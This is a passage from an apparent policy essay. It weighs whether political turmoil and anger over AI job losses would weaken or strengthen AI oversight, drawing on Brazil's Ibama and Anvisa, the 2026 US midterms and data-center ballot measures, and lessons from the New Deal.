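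Populism is a poor general explanation of why countries leave international organizations. *Hello, goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, examined about 200 withdrawals since 1945 and found that disagreements with other members and the departure of other countries mattered more than nationalism. The study covers only formal exits, so it would miss a government that stayed in an organization but stopped cooperating.

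Populists can also make agreements that last. In 2018 Greece's Syriza-led government settled a nearly three-decade dispute over the name of what is now North Macedonia. Syriza's coalition partner quit over the deal. The conservatives had opposed it too, but they kept it after winning the 2019 election.

AI agreements would be harder to keep than North Macedonia's. Anyone could see whether it had changed its road signs, but a country might train a forbidden AI system in secret. To detect this, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into sensitive facilities, and a nationalist party could easily campaign against that.

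### Two Brazilian regulators under one president

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's populist president from 2019 to 2022, clashed with both Ibama, the environmental agency, and Anvisa, which approves medicines and vaccines, but the two agencies fared differently.

Ibama, Brazil's environmental agency, fines people who illegally clear the Amazon forest. Jair Bolsonaro campaigned against these fines, and within two months of his becoming president, his environment minister dismissed 21 of the agency's 27 regional heads. A decree in April 2019 then added a conciliation stage that delayed the collection of fines. Annual deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon rose from about 7,500 square kilometers in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021. High beef and soy prices may have contributed, but illegal clearing had also become less risky.

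Anvisa withstood the pressure better. Bolsonaro disparaged COVID-19 vaccines and said that Brazil would not buy a Chinese one, but in January 2021 Anvisa authorized that vaccine and another. When Anvisa later approved vaccinating young children, Bolsonaro threatened to publish the names of the officials responsible. The agency's head, an ally Bolsonaro had appointed, publicly challenged him to produce evidence of wrongdoing or take back his insinuations.

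Anvisa's five directors had fixed terms, so the president could not simply dismiss them. Ibama's leaders had no such protection. This probably helps explain the difference, but public opinion may have mattered as much. Most Brazilians wanted vaccines during the pandemic, while Ibama fined farmers, loggers and miners, many of whom supported Bolsonaro.

The American testing center is more like Ibama in this respect, since the White House could remove its director within days. It also has few obvious defenders among voters, though that could change if people began to see AI as an immediate danger.

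Ibama's later recovery is encouraging. After a new government took office in January 2023, annual deforestation fell to about 6,300 square kilometers in 2024, lower than before Bolsonaro's presidency. Many experienced inspectors had stayed because they were permanent civil servants. An AI agency might not recover so easily, because its specialists could find well-paid work at the companies whose systems they used to test.

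### How fast AI, politics and agencies change

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts AI as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds at half of them. At that pace, AI that could do one-hour tasks would be able to do 11-hour tasks two years later, and tasks of more than nine working weeks after five years.

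Politics and agencies change more slowly, except when someone dismisses the staff.

| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| Length of tasks that AI can complete doubles | About 7 months |
| White House removes the American center's director | 4 days |
| Ibama loses most of its regional heads | 2 months |
| Far-right gains fade after a banking crisis | 5 to 8 years |
| Average episode of democratic backsliding (Rau and Stokes) | 9 years |
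| Ibama brings deforestation below its earlier level under a new government | Less than 2 years |
| EU's AI law goes from proposal to enforcement against model providers | More than 5 years |

Leaders can therefore damage an agency much faster than their successors can rebuild it. Even a two-year gap would harm AI oversight, because a returning team would have only old tests for much more capable models. Forest inspectors don't have this problem, since illegal clearing looks much the same from one year to the next.

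Expanding an oversight team also takes time, even in calm conditions. Eight think tanks have asked the EU to expand its 36-person team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about six times while the team grew just over fourfold. Britain built its institute faster, partly because it didn't wait for a law.

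The same comparison is also a reason to doubt premise 4. Voters can usually change a government only at elections. If mass layoffs began in early 2029, for example, Americans could not choose a new president until November 2032. By then, AI would have gone through more than six doublings, and the most dangerous period might already have passed. The argument is strongest if the job losses come well before AI becomes dangerous, or if the turmoil distracts the sitting government instead of replacing it.

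### Whether upheaval would make much difference

Oversight can also fail for reasons unrelated to unemployment. Axios describes the White House's earlier approach as rapid innovation without guardrails, meant to beat China. Transformer reports that when the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models in 2026, presidential advisers and business leaders fought over the decision, and the testing center's evaluations seem to have had little influence.

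Stable governments may also prefer not to regulate, and none of the three described here was facing mass unemployment. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the accord's launch, the US vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the British government has struggled to agree on how far its rules should go. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product.

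These cases weaken the claim that upheaval would be the main reason for bad oversight, but they don't show that upheaval would be harmless. Suppose a strong agency finds 80 of every 100 dangerous flaws and a weak one finds 20. If upheaval halves the performance of both, the strong agency misses 40 more flaws and the weak one misses 10 more. Premise 4 therefore matters most where oversight is already good or about to improve.

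A working agency is also useful to a government that currently ignores it, because the government may change its mind. When the White House became more interested in testing in May 2026, it already had a center with trained staff and agreements in place. If turmoil had driven those staff away, the White House's new interest would have achieved much less.

Perhaps small technical agencies escape the notice of politicians who are fighting over larger issues. Britain's institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. The newest government promoted Jade Leung to vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026) and promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This is good evidence that an agency can survive ordinary changes of government without a statute.

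But small size did not protect the American center's director, and the Italian town halls with senior managers typically had only about four of them. An AI agency would also be least likely to escape notice if AI had put millions of people out of work, because AI's regulators would then be at the center of national politics.

AI could also make governments more capable. Britain is putting £70 million into a center that will use AI to look for security flaws in essential infrastructure. AI could run thousands of safety tests overnight, letting a team of 36 do the work of several hundred. An agency that lost half its staff might then keep most of its testing capacity.

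AI also gives agencies more to do, including processing the flood of letters and complaints that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe. Whether an agency gains overall depends on how quickly it adopts AI compared with the companies and citizens who write to it.

Governments may also depend on the companies they supervise for these tools. A new British laboratory for biological threats will receive up to £200 million in credits to use AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits are a sensible way to get the best technology, but a ministry that relied on them might hesitate to punish the donors. An agency with excellent AI tools would still need a company's consent, or legal authority, to examine a model before its release.

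## Whether anger over job losses could strengthen AI regulation

An AI agency is easy to weaken when few voters care about it, but anger over lost jobs could make millions care enough to choose candidates for their positions on AI. Politicians who promised to restrain AI companies would then win, and their laws could give overseers the staff, money and legal powers they now lack. In that case, political upheaval would strengthen oversight, contrary to premise 4.

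Public pressure to regulate AI could begin before many people lose their jobs, because the fear of losing them is enough. US unemployment is only 4.0%, but Cameron cites an October 2026 report from the retirement company TIAA in which 40% of those surveyed, and 51% of the youngest adults, considered AI at work a threat to their retirement plans. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Pew finding from March 2026 that only 10% of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI. McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, and that the near-absence of federal regulation can't last through the coming job losses.

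It is doubtful that anger over job losses would lead to laws that make AI safer. A voter angry about losing a job may want a tax on automation, cheaper electricity or a new president, but none of these would require developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. The side opposed to development won 40 of them. According to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they turned down a review requirement for data centers and other developments. (Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two exceptions.)

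Ohio had 21 of the data center measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Conneaut and Defiance banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua and Urbana banned all data centers.

The result probably overstates national opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already upset. But seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community in a May Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

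These votes are weak evidence about whether voters fear losing jobs to AI. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land and noise, and Reason considers electricity prices the main one. In focus groups, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard people describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". That complaint is about how few jobs data centers bring rather than the jobs AI might destroy.

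### Whether AI decided many races

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and commentators disagree about how much AI had to do with it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers helped them, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about AI. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all campaigned on a hard line against data centers. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

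Both sides can cite polls. Before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected surveys in which hardly anyone named AI as the top issue. After the election, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cited an exit poll in which most voters said AI mattered a great deal.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | US voters | Most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | AI or data centers: under 0.5% | Hashim and colleagues |
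| Reuters/Ipsos, October | US voters | "The most important problem facing the US today" | AI: 3% | Hashim and colleagues |
| NBC News, October | US voters | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centers: 3% | Reason |
| Cygnal, after the election | US voters | What drove their vote | AI: 1%, the lowest of the options | Mills |
| NBC News exit poll, November | People who voted | Whether AI and data centers were a factor in their vote | Crucial or major factor: 56% | Gage |
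| Bowling Green State University, October | Ohioans | A temporary ban on new data centers | In favor: 71% | Trapnell |

These answers are compatible because a voter can name only one top issue but any number of major factors. If 100 voters all put the cost of living first and 56 of them also called data centers a major factor, data centers would get 0% in the first poll and 56% in the second. Asking about data centers by name also reminds people of them.

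Neither kind of question shows how many people changed their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. But even a small group of voters who switched could matter in a close race.

The results for individual candidates are just as hard to interpret. Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI "boosters". This would suggest that supporting AI hurt them only if boosters were much rarer among the Republicans who won, but congressional Republicans as a group leaned toward the booster side on data centers. On the other hand, Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also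 turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to gain from the issue. Or Democrats may have run those ads in districts that were harder to win.

#### What the campaign money bought

Super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate with candidates, tested more directly whether a position on AI regulation wins elections. Gage reports that AI-focused groups spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from industry-backed groups and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The main industry network, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. It aimed to discourage regulation, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The largest donor to the rival Public First network was also an AI company, Anthropic, which gave the network's nonprofit arm $40 million.

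The industry network lost all three of the races that Gage counts as competitive, while Public First had several notable wins. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports. But sorting the candidates Gage names by party suggests a simpler explanation. (The table leaves out the industry network's wins in safe seats.)

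| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First (safety) | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

Democrats won and Republicans mostly lost, whichever network supported them. In Florida's 25th district, the industry network backed the Democrat and the safety network backed the Republican, and the Democrat won. Two other groups attack candidates close to the AI industry, and all ten of the candidates they targeted lost (11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted, is counted twice). Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effects of the money from those of the Democratic wave.

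Politicians may draw a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports, and that could be enough to change policy. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less now, but the industry network still has more than $20 million and plans to return in 2028.

#### What Congress might pass

Hashim expects a strong law in early 2027, with safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. On the early counts, Democrats could have 56 of 100 senators and as many as 261 of 435 House members. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. The law therefore depends heavily on whether President Trump would sign it.

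Democrats also have to agree with one another. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the pressure to deliver results to divide the party, whose many new members agree on little about AI. Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that political attention to AI can fade if it isn't tied to a popular policy. No such policy exists yet for jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns and heard young union members in Michigan worry about AI, told the panel Mills covered that nobody has a robust set of answers.

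### What parliaments propose

The study of 33 parliaments by Chueri and Törnberg suggests that politicians elsewhere have not turned fear for jobs into a demand for strict rules either. They used a language model to find and sort 5,317 speeches that connect AI with work, and checked its choices against those of human readers. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55% were to invest in AI and help firms adopt it, 22% were to regulate or restrict it, 21% were training, and only 2% were compensation for workers, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income.

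The radical left mostly proposed regulation, the greens were evenly split between regulation and investment, and every other party family, including the social democrats, leaned toward investment. Speakers who described AI as a threat to work usually proposed regulation. This fits the hypothesis that anger over job losses could strengthen regulation, since more visible losses could lead more speakers to propose it. But parties in government were friendlier to AI than parties in opposition, so a party that wins an election by criticizing AI companies may soften its position once it needs the investment.

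Even the proposals to regulate AI mostly addressed issues other than danger. The largest share, 36%, concerned copyright and creative work, and 27% concerned protection against job loss. The rest were about either rules compatible with innovation or software that manages workers. The study covers only speeches that mention work, so it would miss a speech about engineered diseases that doesn't mention work.

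Its figures allow a rough test of whether talk about jobs crowds out other concerns about AI. Between 2023 and early 2026, speeches about AI rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of all speeches, and the share of them that concerned work rose from 18% to 34%. Speeches about AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, but speeches about AI that did not concern work also rose, from about 0.9% to 1.1%. This is only mildly reassuring, because those other speeches cover much besides safety.

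### Three different demands

People who want politicians to "do something about AI" may want rules against catastrophic risk, protection for jobs, or limits on data centers. A campaign can promise all three together, but they would affect safety very differently.

Only rules against catastrophic risk are aimed at the problem. Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One, another member of the panel, wants a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before companies deploy them. Such rules can still fail, for example if they cover only models sold to the public while a company uses a more dangerous one internally. They could even take the place of better work, if an agency's few engineers check paperwork instead of testing models.

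Job protection includes taxes on automation, limits on layoffs and requirements that a person approve certain decisions. Requiring human approval might help safety a little by keeping people where they could notice a system misbehaving. A tax on automation might also slow investment in AI. But a company could develop a model capable of designing a virus without anyone losing a job, so most job protection would not address that danger. Job protection could also displace safety rules. A company might accept a tax that pays for retraining in return for weaker testing requirements, and many voters would consider that a good deal.

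Limits on data centers could slow the development of dangerous AI, because training and running the largest models takes enormous computing power. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data center capacity. But a local ban mostly moves a data center to the next county, or to a country with weaker oversight. A pause also helps only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Once a town has stopped its data center, the campaign's organizers may feel that they have won and stop campaigning.

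Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to connect the demands by calling for a national moratorium on data center construction until strong AI regulations are in place. This would give the industry a reason to accept regulation, but its effect on safety would depend on what the regulations required.

The 2026 campaigns mixed these demands. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Hashim and colleagues mention a Montana advertisement in which a safety researcher warned of human extinction. Public First's group for supporting Democrats is called Jobs and Democracy. Its organizers are mainly worried about catastrophic risk, but they apparently think it is better to mention jobs in the name.

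### Whether worry about jobs raises support for safety rules

In experiments that Battiston and colleagues ran or described, warnings about AI and work can raise demand for political intervention and affect support for AI regulation. This comes close to showing that anger over job losses could strengthen AI regulation, but "intervention" and "regulation" are broad words, and someone could support both without caring about tests for biological weapons.

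Related experiments suggest that worries about job losses and about catastrophe do not compete much. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The question here is the reverse, whether attention to jobs reduces concern about catastrophe, but the result is still evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI.

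Legislators have limited time, however. Even if voters support both a layoff rule and a testing rule, a committee with three months and a small staff may finish only one, probably the one voters ask about most.

### The New Deal

The United States in the 1930s is the best example of mass unemployment leading to stronger government. Unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933. Between 1933 and 1939, under President Franklin Roosevelt, the federal civilian workforce grew from about 600,000 to 950,000. Congress created three agencies, which still exist, to insure bank deposits, police the stock market and oversee disputes between unions and employers. Germany also had mass unemployment in the early 1930s, but it lost its democracy.

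Several conditions helped turn public anger into reform in the United States during the Depression. The main opposition party took up the anger, so voters didn't need a new party. Roosevelt's Democrats won 313 of 435 House seats in 1932, while the Communist candidate for president got about 0.3% of the vote. The US government could also borrow money, unlike Germany's. Officials could copy state laws, since many states already regulated the sale of shares and Wisconsin had passed an unemployment insurance law in 1932. Senate hearings had also exposed specific abuses by individual bankers, so Congress knew what to prohibit.

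The slump also made it easier for the federal government to hire. Young lawyers who would normally have joined private firms went to Washington because the firms had little work for them. An AI boom would make the most important specialists harder to hire, because AI companies would still be competing for them even if millions of office workers were unemployed.

Some of the other conditions hold today. The main opposition party has taken up the issue and won large majorities, and several draft bills exist. But Roosevelt's party held the presidency as well as Congress. Even so, the Supreme Court struck down major parts of his program in 1935 and 1936, and began to uphold such laws only in 1937.

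Timing is the biggest difference. The stock market crashed in October 1929, and Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 1934, 56 months later. At the pace METR measured, the tasks AI can complete would become 256 times as long in 56 months, after eight doublings. McGuire cites two studies that put the doubling time at about four months since 2024, which would mean 14 doublings. If politicians act only after voters lose their jobs, regulation could come long after AI becomes dangerous.

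### Rules written late and in anger

McGuire warns that time is running out to design good AI policy in advance. Once job losses force governments to act, they may choose whatever is quickest or most popular. McGuire thinks a harsh halt to AI development would be as politically unsustainable as almost no regulation, so a government that rushed from little regulation to a halt might soon have to back down. McGuire's own proposals include testing AI for safety before release, as is done with medicines, and sharing the economic gains more widely.

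The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 was a hurried New Deal law that failed. It let industries draw up their own codes on wages and competition, and many used them to keep prices high. The government approved more than 500 codes in under two years, far more than it could enforce, before the Supreme Court unanimously struck the system down. Legislators hurrying to pass an AI law could make a similar mistake by leaving AI companies to write the safety tests, since the companies employ most of the people who know how.

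But anger also produced one of the New Deal's most successful rules. Many bankers opposed federal deposit insurance, and Roosevelt had doubts about it, but the public wanted it and Congress passed it in the same month as the failed industrial codes. About 4,000 banks suspended business in 1933, while only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Although deposit insurance passed quickly, Congress didn't have to design it from scratch, because members had introduced about 150 proposals for it since 1886.
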